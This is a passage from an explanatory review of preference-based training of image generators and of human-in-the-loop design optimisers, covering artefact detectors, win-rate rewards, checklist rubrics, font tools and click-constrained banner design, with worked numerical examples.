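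Hong and colleagues' detector, ArtifactReward, targets that gap. It prompts Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model that can read images, to judge whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts, and uses the probability of "no" as the score. The researchers had software rewrite the question repeatedly to fit about 200 labelled examples. The final version scored the clean image higher in 161 of the 202 pairs (80%). That figure would be too high if any of the examples also appeared in the test pairs.

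Adding the detector to HPS training raised the WISE realism score from 0.45 to 0.58 for the smaller Janus-Pro and from 0.47 to 0.66 for the larger one. The benchmark's aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55 for the smaller model and from 0.65 to 0.58 for the larger. Hong and colleagues see this drop as an expected result of less exaggerated colour. The improvement in realism is large and appeared in every setting they tested, but GPT-4o was again the judge. An artefact that both GPT-4o and Qwen fail to detect would not show up in these results.

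Wang and colleagues' method, Pref-GRPO, has a model compare every pair of images in a group, then rewards each image according to the share of comparisons it wins. They argue that ordinary scores within a group are often so close that dividing by their standard deviation turns trivial differences into large advantages.

For example, four images with scores of 0.281, 0.282, 0.283 and 0.284 have advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 give the same advantages, though the differences between the scores are a hundred times as large.

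However, win rates don't solve this problem. If the four images win none, one, two and three of their comparisons, their advantages are again −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Win rates do reduce the influence of extreme scores. If the top image had scored 0.290 instead of 0.284, its advantage would be 1.70 under the ordinary method but still 1.34 under win rates. This should slow the drift toward images that a preference model greatly overrates. It can't stop the drift if the bias is consistent, because if a model always favours the more saturated of two images, the most saturated one will win every comparison.

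To isolate the effect of win rates, Wang and colleagues calculated them from UnifiedReward's own scores. The drift toward dark images was much weaker in their samples, but the UniGenBench score rose only from 63.6 to 64.3. The full method, which uses a separate model to compare images directly, reached 69.5, so most of the measured gain came from the comparison model rather than the switch to win rates. The extra comparisons are still practical, increasing scoring time from 3 to 7 seconds per step for groups of eight images.

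### Five million votes and a checklist

Ban and colleagues combined several of these remedies. Most of them work at Arena, a company that runs a website where people vote between images from unnamed generators. They trained a preference model on about 5 million of these votes, cast between April 2025 and June 2026 on images from more than 100 generators. They then used the model to retrain FLUX.2-dev, a 32-billion-parameter generator.

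Even with so many votes, training on preference alone did not keep improving the images. The preference score kept rising, but image quality soon levelled off and then fell, the same pattern that Gao and colleagues had found in language models. The images were increasingly missing things requested in the prompt. Ban and colleagues argue that this happens because a single score lets better looks make up for missing content, and looks are easier to improve.

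They therefore added a rubric, a checklist of about 18 yes-or-no questions for each prompt. A model answers these questions for each new image. For a colouring-book page with a mandala made of moons, tiny skulls, cassettes and keys, the questions include whether there is a mandala, whether it is symmetrical and whether the skulls are tiny. If there are no skulls, the question about their size automatically counts as a "no".

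A generator can satisfy the checklist by cluttering the picture with extra objects that make the required ones easier to recognise. A second checklist therefore penalises additions that the prompt didn't request. Ban and colleagues apply it only to strict prompts, such as one for a spaceship "with no background". For a prompt like "cat in red moccasins", they leave the generator free to invent the surroundings.

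They also wrote detectors for the two drifts they had seen, garbled text and unwanted photorealism. It is hard to judge whether a single picture is too photographic, so the second detector compares it with the original generator's picture for the same prompt. If either detector finds a problem, the software sets any positive preference reward to 0. A flagged image that scored 1.5 standard deviations above average on preference therefore gets 0, while a score of −0.5 is unchanged. Images that pass get no bonus, so the generator can't raise its reward just by satisfying the detectors.

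The table shows how often Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash model judged an image from the retrained generator better than one from the original.

| Rewards used in training | Win rate against the original |
|---|---|
| Checklist of requested content only | 36.6% |
| Preference only | 50.7% |
| Preference and requested content | 58.9% |
| Same, with additions penalised on every prompt | 60.5% |
| Same, with additions penalised on strict prompts only | 64.2% |
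| Same, with detectors as vetoes | 63.5% |
| Average of the last two generators' weights | 66.0% |

Neither the preference model nor the first checklist worked well alone, but together they did much better. The detectors did not raise the overall win rate, but they did produce more wins for clean text, which seems to have helped when the researchers averaged the two generators. When the researchers used the detectors as an extra reward instead of a veto, the win rate was only 52.6%. Hong and colleagues had good results with a detector as an extra reward, but they used a different generator, detector and judge, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

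These win rates are probably a little too high. For each run, the researchers saved five versions of the generator and reported the one that did best on these prompts, so the results are subject to the optimiser's curse. On 791 prompts not used for that selection, the final generator won 60.1% of the time. Ban and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to simpler prompts, which may also have contributed. They ran each experiment only once.

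Votes from real people are more convincing. On Arena's public leaderboard, where voters don't know which generator made which image, the final retrained version of FLUX.2-dev scored 1,202, compared with 1,133 for the original. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 69-point gap means the retrained version should win about 60% of direct comparisons with the original. A simpler version of the method raised the score of Ideogram 4, already the best open generator on the leaderboard, by 19.5 points, which corresponds to winning 53% of the time.

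The same website supplied the votes for training and testing, so the results show that the method pleases Arena's voters. People who use a generator for their own work may judge it differently, especially after spending more time with an image than it takes to vote.

### Pleasing most voters

Nearly everyone would consider a duplicated limb or a page of garbled text a failure. The retrained generator can also fail a particular user by making images that most people like but that user doesn't. The preference model may have predicted the crowd's votes perfectly, in which case there is no error for a detector to find.

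Suppose 70% of voters always prefer vivid pictures and 30% muted ones. The Bradley–Terry model then scores vivid pictures higher by ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. If the original generator made equal numbers of both, everyone got the kind they like half the time. A generator trained only to raise the score makes vivid pictures every time, so the 70% always get the kind they like and the 30% never do. Average satisfaction rises from 50% to 70%, and the leaderboard would show a clear improvement.

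Collecting more votes would only make the 70% estimate more precise. With a KL penalty of β = 1, 30% of the pictures would still be muted, but they would go to people at random, so someone who likes muted pictures would get one less often than before. With β = 0.1, muted pictures would almost disappear.

People can protect some preferences by putting them in the prompt, as long as the generator still follows it. In one of Ban and colleagues' examples, the prompt specified the style of the storybook illustrator Elsa Beskow. The original generator kept to that style, but the retrained one drifted toward photorealism. The checklists and the photorealism detector are therefore useful for people with unusual tastes as well as for catching errors, but they can't protect a preference that the person never mentions or can't describe.

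Arena's results don't show how common this second failure is. If the retrained FLUX.2-dev wins 60% of direct comparisons, voters choose the original in the other 40%. That split could reflect different tastes or only noise, as with the designers who disagreed about app screens.

Repeated comparisons by the same people could distinguish these two possibilities. If 200 people each compared the two generators on 50 prompts, and everyone had the same 60% chance of choosing the retrained one each time, about 95% of them would choose it between 46% and 74% of the time. A much wider spread would mean that some people consistently prefer the original.

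Until someone runs that test, a design tool could keep both generators and take two images from each for a four-image shortlist. If a person repeatedly picks the original generator's images, the tool could then show that person more of them, regardless of what most people prefer.

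## Designers working with an optimiser

Most of the tools described so far decide which designs a person sees, and the person can only choose among them. *Investigating Positive and Negative Qualities of Human-in-the-Loop Optimization for Designing Interaction Techniques* (Chan, Dudley and colleagues, 2022) tested what designers gain and lose when software leads this way. The design task aimed for speed and accuracy, which the researchers could measure, so the experiment provides evidence about control over the design process, not about how well software can predict taste.

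### Forty novices and a virtual hand

The task was to improve a way of touching distant objects in virtual reality. Close to the body, the user's virtual hand follows the real one. Beyond a certain distance, it moves further than the real hand, which lets the user reach faraway objects but can make it easier to overshoot them. The designers could change where this extra movement starts and how strong it is, as well as the timing and strength of a vibration that signals that the user has reached the target.

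Chan and colleagues recruited 40 novice designers, most of them master's students, and randomly assigned half of them to search for designs themselves. These designers had up to an hour to set the four values with sliders, try them on a few targets, and run a full test of 36 targets whenever they liked. For the other 20, a Bayesian optimiser chose 40 designs, the first ten at random, and the designers ran a full test of each one. Both groups then submitted three designs, but the second group had to pick theirs from the best trade-offs between speed and accuracy that the optimiser had found.

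| Average per designer | Designer in charge | Optimiser in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Time to touch a target | 1,120 ms | 1,185 ms |
| Spatial error (overshoot) | 2.2 cm | 1.5 cm |
| Designs tried | 271 | 40 |
| Full tests | 12.5 | 40 |
| Time spent designing | 52 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Expressiveness score | 44.9 | 23.0 |
| Mental demand score | 14.9 | 8.4 |
| Effort score | 24.9 | 13.7 |

The difference was significant for spatial error but not for completion time. Designers led by the optimiser reported significantly less agency (the sense of directing the design), ownership of the result and ability to express themselves. They also reported significantly less mental demand and effort. The two groups did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were with their designs or how confident they were that the designs were the best possible.

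The optimiser may not account for all of the reduction in error, because the designers tested the designs on themselves and some of the extra accuracy could come from practice. Those working with the optimiser touched 1,440 targets in forty full tests, while the designers in charge touched about 450 in full tests, plus those in their quick trials. The researchers measured the submitted designs again in a separate session, but this did not correct for the difference in practice. One designer in charge also admitted to working more on speed than on accuracy, so some of this group may have chosen a different trade-off between the two.

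### Stuck on an early idea, or unable to state one

Design fixation is the tendency to stay with an early idea and overlook better ones. To look for it, Chan and colleagues divided the range of each setting in half, which split the possible designs into 16 blocks. The optimiser's 40 designs fell in about one and a half times as many blocks as the 271 designs people tried on their own.

The designers' comments fit this explanation. Six of the 20 designers in charge described something like fixation, such as spending most of their time fine-tuning while knowing they had left many alternatives untried. One was dissatisfied but did not want to start again, because that would be "another long investment". An optimiser is not limited by this reluctance and can show people designs they would not have tried.

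However, wide coverage is easy to achieve. Ten random designs would reach 7.6 of the 16 blocks on average, and 40 would reach 14.8, so the optimiser's broad coverage doesn't show that it searched well. Fine-tuning is also sensible once a designer has found a good area. The higher spatial error is better evidence that some designers settled too early, although the doubt about practice still applies.

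The other interpretation is that the optimiser left designers without a way to say what they wanted. "I knew what I wanted", said one designer, who had hoped for a smaller gap between the vibration and the touch but never got it. Another wanted to be able to tell the software that he disliked a design, and a third resented having to test designs that he knew wouldn't work. Some felt they were working for the software. Two said that the software should take responsibility for the result because it had taken the lead.

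Others felt involved anyway. One pointed out that the software couldn't continue without the trials he completed, and another felt part of the design once he noticed his performance improving.

Both readings can be true, and the experiment can't separate them because the designers led by the optimiser received unfamiliar suggestions and lost their sliders at the same time. A tool could offer the suggestions and keep the sliders.

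Being unable to state an idea directly also matters more when the goal is to satisfy someone's taste. The designer might have been wrong about the smaller gap, and a full test could have shown whether it improved speed or accuracy. But if a person editing a photo wants warmer shadows, that wish is itself evidence of their preference. A tool that accepts only choices between photos has to infer that preference over several rounds.

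### Ruling out designs, or asking in words

Six of the seven researchers from this experiment later developed a cooperative version, described in *Cooperative Multi-Objective Bayesian Design Optimization* (Mo, Dudley and colleagues, 2024). It lets designers move the sliders themselves and mark parts of the design space for the optimiser to avoid, which addresses the complaint about having to test designs that clearly won't work. Designers explored more widely with this system than on their own. Their results were comparable to those of an optimiser running without their input, and they reached them more efficiently and felt much more engaged.

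However, a designer's fixation could also limit the optimiser's search. If the designer rules out small text and the best design has small text, the optimiser will never test that design and so can't correct the mistake.

Niwa, Koyama and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Design Optimization through Natural Language Interaction*, let designers make requests in ordinary language instead. Each round has four steps:

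1. The designer can type a request, such as a preference for larger text.
2. The optimiser generates eight promising designs that differ from one another.
3. A language model picks the one that best fits the request and explains its choice.
4. The designer tests that design, changes it with sliders or makes another request.

The researchers compared this system with sliders alone and with an optimiser that allowed no intervention. Eighteen people with experience in interface design or software development used all three to adjust web apps, including a social network and a restaurant map. Each app had five settings and two goals, such as speed and accuracy.

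They measured the results by hypervolume, which increases when designs do better on either goal or offer a wider range of good trade-offs. Suppose both goals run from 0 to 1. A design that scores 0.6 on one and 0.5 on the other covers a rectangle of area 0.30 on a graph. A second design that scores 0.3 and 0.9 covers 0.27, of which 0.15 overlaps with the first. The hypervolume is the total area the two designs cover, 0.42.

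The optimiser alone achieved a significantly higher hypervolume than either the language system or the sliders. The language system's advantage over the sliders was not significant (p = 0.071). The language system gave people significantly more agency than the optimiser alone, and about as much as the sliders. Twelve of the 18 participants preferred the language system, three preferred the sliders and three preferred the optimiser.

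People liked having a say even though it made the measured results worse. Niwa and colleagues suggest that the results were worse because the design that best fits a request is often not the one the optimiser would have tested next.

The experiment may exaggerate the drawbacks of giving people a say. No users tested the apps. The scores came from formulas with a single smooth peak for each goal, plus random noise, which is an easy problem for an optimiser. The designers' knowledge of real users could help only where it matched the formulas.

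In a second experiment, 12 people used both the language system and Mo and colleagues' system. The hypervolumes from the two systems did not differ significantly. The language system took less work, and eight of the 12 preferred it, but people felt more agency with the other system. One participant liked being able to say "make it more accurate!" to the language system without understanding the settings. Another trusted Mo and colleagues' system more because it seemed to be "really listening to me". That system displayed the excluded regions, so people could check that it had followed their instructions.

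With the language system, people had only the explanation to rely on, and ratings of trust and transparency were not significantly higher. The explanation covers the choice of one design from eight candidates, but the language model did not generate those candidates. If none of them fits the request, the designer gets a design that doesn't fit. One participant who asked for a score of at least 80 on one goal found that the results didn't quite match.

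About 91% of the 187 requests in the two experiments mentioned an outcome, such as better accuracy, and only 17% mentioned a particular setting. The optimiser was already trying to improve every outcome, so these outcome requests mainly tell it which one matters more, which is useful when a project has two measured goals. In a tool that learns taste, the equivalent request would be "make it nicer", which gives the software almost no information. People would have to describe colours, shapes or moods, and many use such tools because they find that difficult.

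### Taking back an answer

*FontCraft* (Tatsukawa, Qi and colleagues, 2025) returns control to the user in a tool that does learn people's preferences. It helps people without training design a font, using preferential Bayesian optimisation to search a font generator's internal style settings. In each round, the user moves a single slider, of the kind that came before Sequential Gallery's grid, to the point they prefer between the current best style and a promising new one.

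The user can also change where the slider leads. If they type a description such as "thick and cute" or provide a picture of some lettering, the software averages the styles of the five closest fonts in a collection of 1,169. If they choose an existing font, it uses that font directly. The next slider runs from the user's current style towards the resulting reference style. The software learns only from where the user stops the slider, not from the reference they asked for, so someone who asks for a thick font and then dislikes it can stay near the thinner end.

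FontCraft also keeps a history, and when a user returns to an earlier step, it deletes their later answers from the model. For example, going back from round eight to the end of round five deletes the answers from rounds six to eight, which helps if those answers led away from the design the user wanted. This partly addresses a problem that Koyama and colleagues noticed in Sequential Gallery, where one person's criteria changed during the session.

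But if the user's taste changed after round five, the first five answers are out of date and only the last three are still useful. FontCraft can remove the early answers only by resetting the search, which also deletes the last three.

Ten people tried to match two fonts by designing the letters A, B and C, with seven minutes for each font. They used both FontCraft and a simpler version with only the slider and a reset button. On a computed measure of visual difference, the letters made with FontCraft were about 5% closer to the first font and 4% closer to the second than those made with the simpler version. They also matched one another better, probably because FontCraft can copy the style of one letter to the rest.

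These gains are small, and the researchers don't report testing whether they could be due to chance. The simpler version also lacked several features, so the results don't show how much the history contributed. But seven participants said the history was useful. One felt freer to experiment because he could always return to a letter he liked.

The researchers asked six of the ten participants whether they had a sense of agency with FontCraft, and all six said yes. The researchers apparently didn't ask this about the simpler version, so the answers don't measure an improvement. However, two people said that the simpler version, which started from a random font, made the process feel like luck.

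As with MultiBO, asking people to match a given target doesn't test whether a tool finds what they like. In a separate demonstration, ten people used FontCraft to design lettering to their own taste for a conference logo or a poster. One noticed that the middle strokes of her H and 5 had faded by accident, and this became her favourite part of the design. She tried but failed to get the same effect in the 2. She had not wanted faded strokes beforehand, so nobody could have predicted from her earlier answers that she would like them. Two professional designers who saw FontCraft wanted to edit the letters directly, which would have let her finish the 2 by hand.

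### A banner that must also attract clicks

Professional designers often have to satisfy someone else as well as themselves. An advertiser, for example, may insist that a web banner gets enough clicks. *Constrained Preferential Bayesian Optimization and Its Application in Banner Ad Design* (Iwai, Kumagae and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that searches for the banner the designer likes best among those with a high enough predicted click-through rate (the share of viewers who click).

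The system keeps two models. One learns the designer's utility from pairwise comparisons, and the other learns how the banner's colours or layout affect the predicted click rate. A separate prediction program, trained on real banners and their measured click rates, supplies the data for the second model. The system chooses each pair by adapting EUBO, the expected utility of the better of two designs:

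score(A, B) = P(A has enough clicks) × P(B has enough clicks) × EUBO(A, B)

For example, suppose the photos in the earlier photo-editing example are banners with the same EUBO scores. The two bluish designs, A and C, scored 0.61 as a pair, and A with the golden design, D, scored 0.76, so EUBO alone would show A with D. Now suppose A and C each have a 90% chance of getting enough clicks and D has a 50% chance. Multiplying each pair's EUBO score by these chances gives 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.61 = 0.49 for A with C and 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.76 = 0.34 for A with D, so the system shows the designer A and C instead.

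A weakness of the formula is that the winning pair can depend on the zero point of utility, which is arbitrary. If every utility were lower by 1, the model would predict the same choices, but the two scores would become −0.32 and −0.11. A with D would now win, because multiplying a negative number by a small probability brings it closer to zero. Iwai and colleagues borrowed the multiplication by a probability from a method based on expected improvement. Expected improvement avoids this problem because it depends only on differences in utility and is never negative. Their version still worked well in simulations, so the weakness may matter little in practice.

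In one simulation, the software recoloured a banner to match a reference image, while a simulated designer always picked the closer of two versions. The banners also had to meet a minimum predicted click rate, set at the average prediction for 1,000 random colourings. About 90% of the banners the software showed met this minimum, and it got closer to the reference than the other methods did. Without first learning about click rates from 1,000 random colourings, however, it did no better than methods that ignored clicks.

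### The designers' verdict

Eleven professional designers from a Japanese advertising agency then tried the system on two banners. They made 50 choices per banner, which took about three and a half minutes at an average of 4.2 seconds per choice. For one banner, the system accounted for the click rate, and the researchers asked the designers to follow only their own preference. For the other, the system did not account for clicks, and the designers had to consider both the click rate and their own preference.

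Most of the 11 designers liked the new system. Seven to nine of them gave a favourable answer to each of the four questions, which covered how it handled clicks and how stressful it was. The instructions alone could explain the lower stress, since they gave people one thing to think about instead of two. The researchers had also told the designers that tests had confirmed the click predictions, though a few designers still didn't fully trust the predictions.

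One designer said that without the constraint, the system often showed her terrible colours, which made the choice trivial. With the constraint, she found choosing harder because both banners were often good. The constraint may have helped by removing illegible or garish versions, whatever its effect on clicks, but the closer choices may also have made her answers noisier.

### Designer, advertiser or viewer?

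The system maximises the designer's preference, but whoever sets the minimum click rate decides how much that preference counts. Suppose a designer likes a muted banner best, a bright one second and a lurid one least, and the banners' predicted click rates are 0.3%, 0.5% and 0.9% respectively. Given the same answers from the designer, the system should choose the muted banner if the minimum is 0.2%, the bright one if it is 0.4% and the lurid one if it is 0.8%.

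Designers can't be relied on to predict what viewers will click. In a preliminary study, Iwai and colleagues asked 12 professional designers to rank three versions of a banner from each of three real campaigns by how many clicks they expected each to get. The designers got the order right in three of 36 cases, while random guessing would get about six right.

The designers' favourite was the version with the most clicks in eight of the 36 cases, compared with 12 expected by chance. With only three campaigns, this is weak evidence that designers' taste and viewers' clicks conflict, and the rankings don't show how much the clicks differed. But the result doesn't support the idea that designers can ignore clicks and expect to get them anyway.

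The system accounts for the advertiser's interest only through a predicted click rate. Iwai and colleagues did not put the new banners online, so their real click rates are unknown. The prediction program may also be less accurate for unusual colours than for banners like those it learned from. A banner whose real click rate is below the required minimum can pass because the program overestimates it, which is a mild form of the optimiser's curse. Requiring a minimum is safer in this respect than maximising clicks, because the system gains little by pushing the predicted rate far above the minimum. Even a correct prediction covers only clicks, while an advertiser presumably also cares about sales and the brand's reputation.

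Viewers have the least direct influence. Their past clicks trained the prediction program, but people can click on a banner because it is misleading or hard to ignore. If one viewer in 200 clicks, the click rate doesn't measure what the other 199 thought. Iwai and colleagues acknowledge that predicted click rates could encourage overly attention-grabbing designs, and they rely on the designer's taste to prevent this. That protects viewers only to the extent that they share the designer's taste or the designer considers them when choosing.

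Researchers could make one banner with the click constraint and one without, show both on an ordinary web page, and ask viewers which they would rather see there. Comparing the answers with actual clicks would show whether the banners that attract the most clicks are also the ones people mind least.
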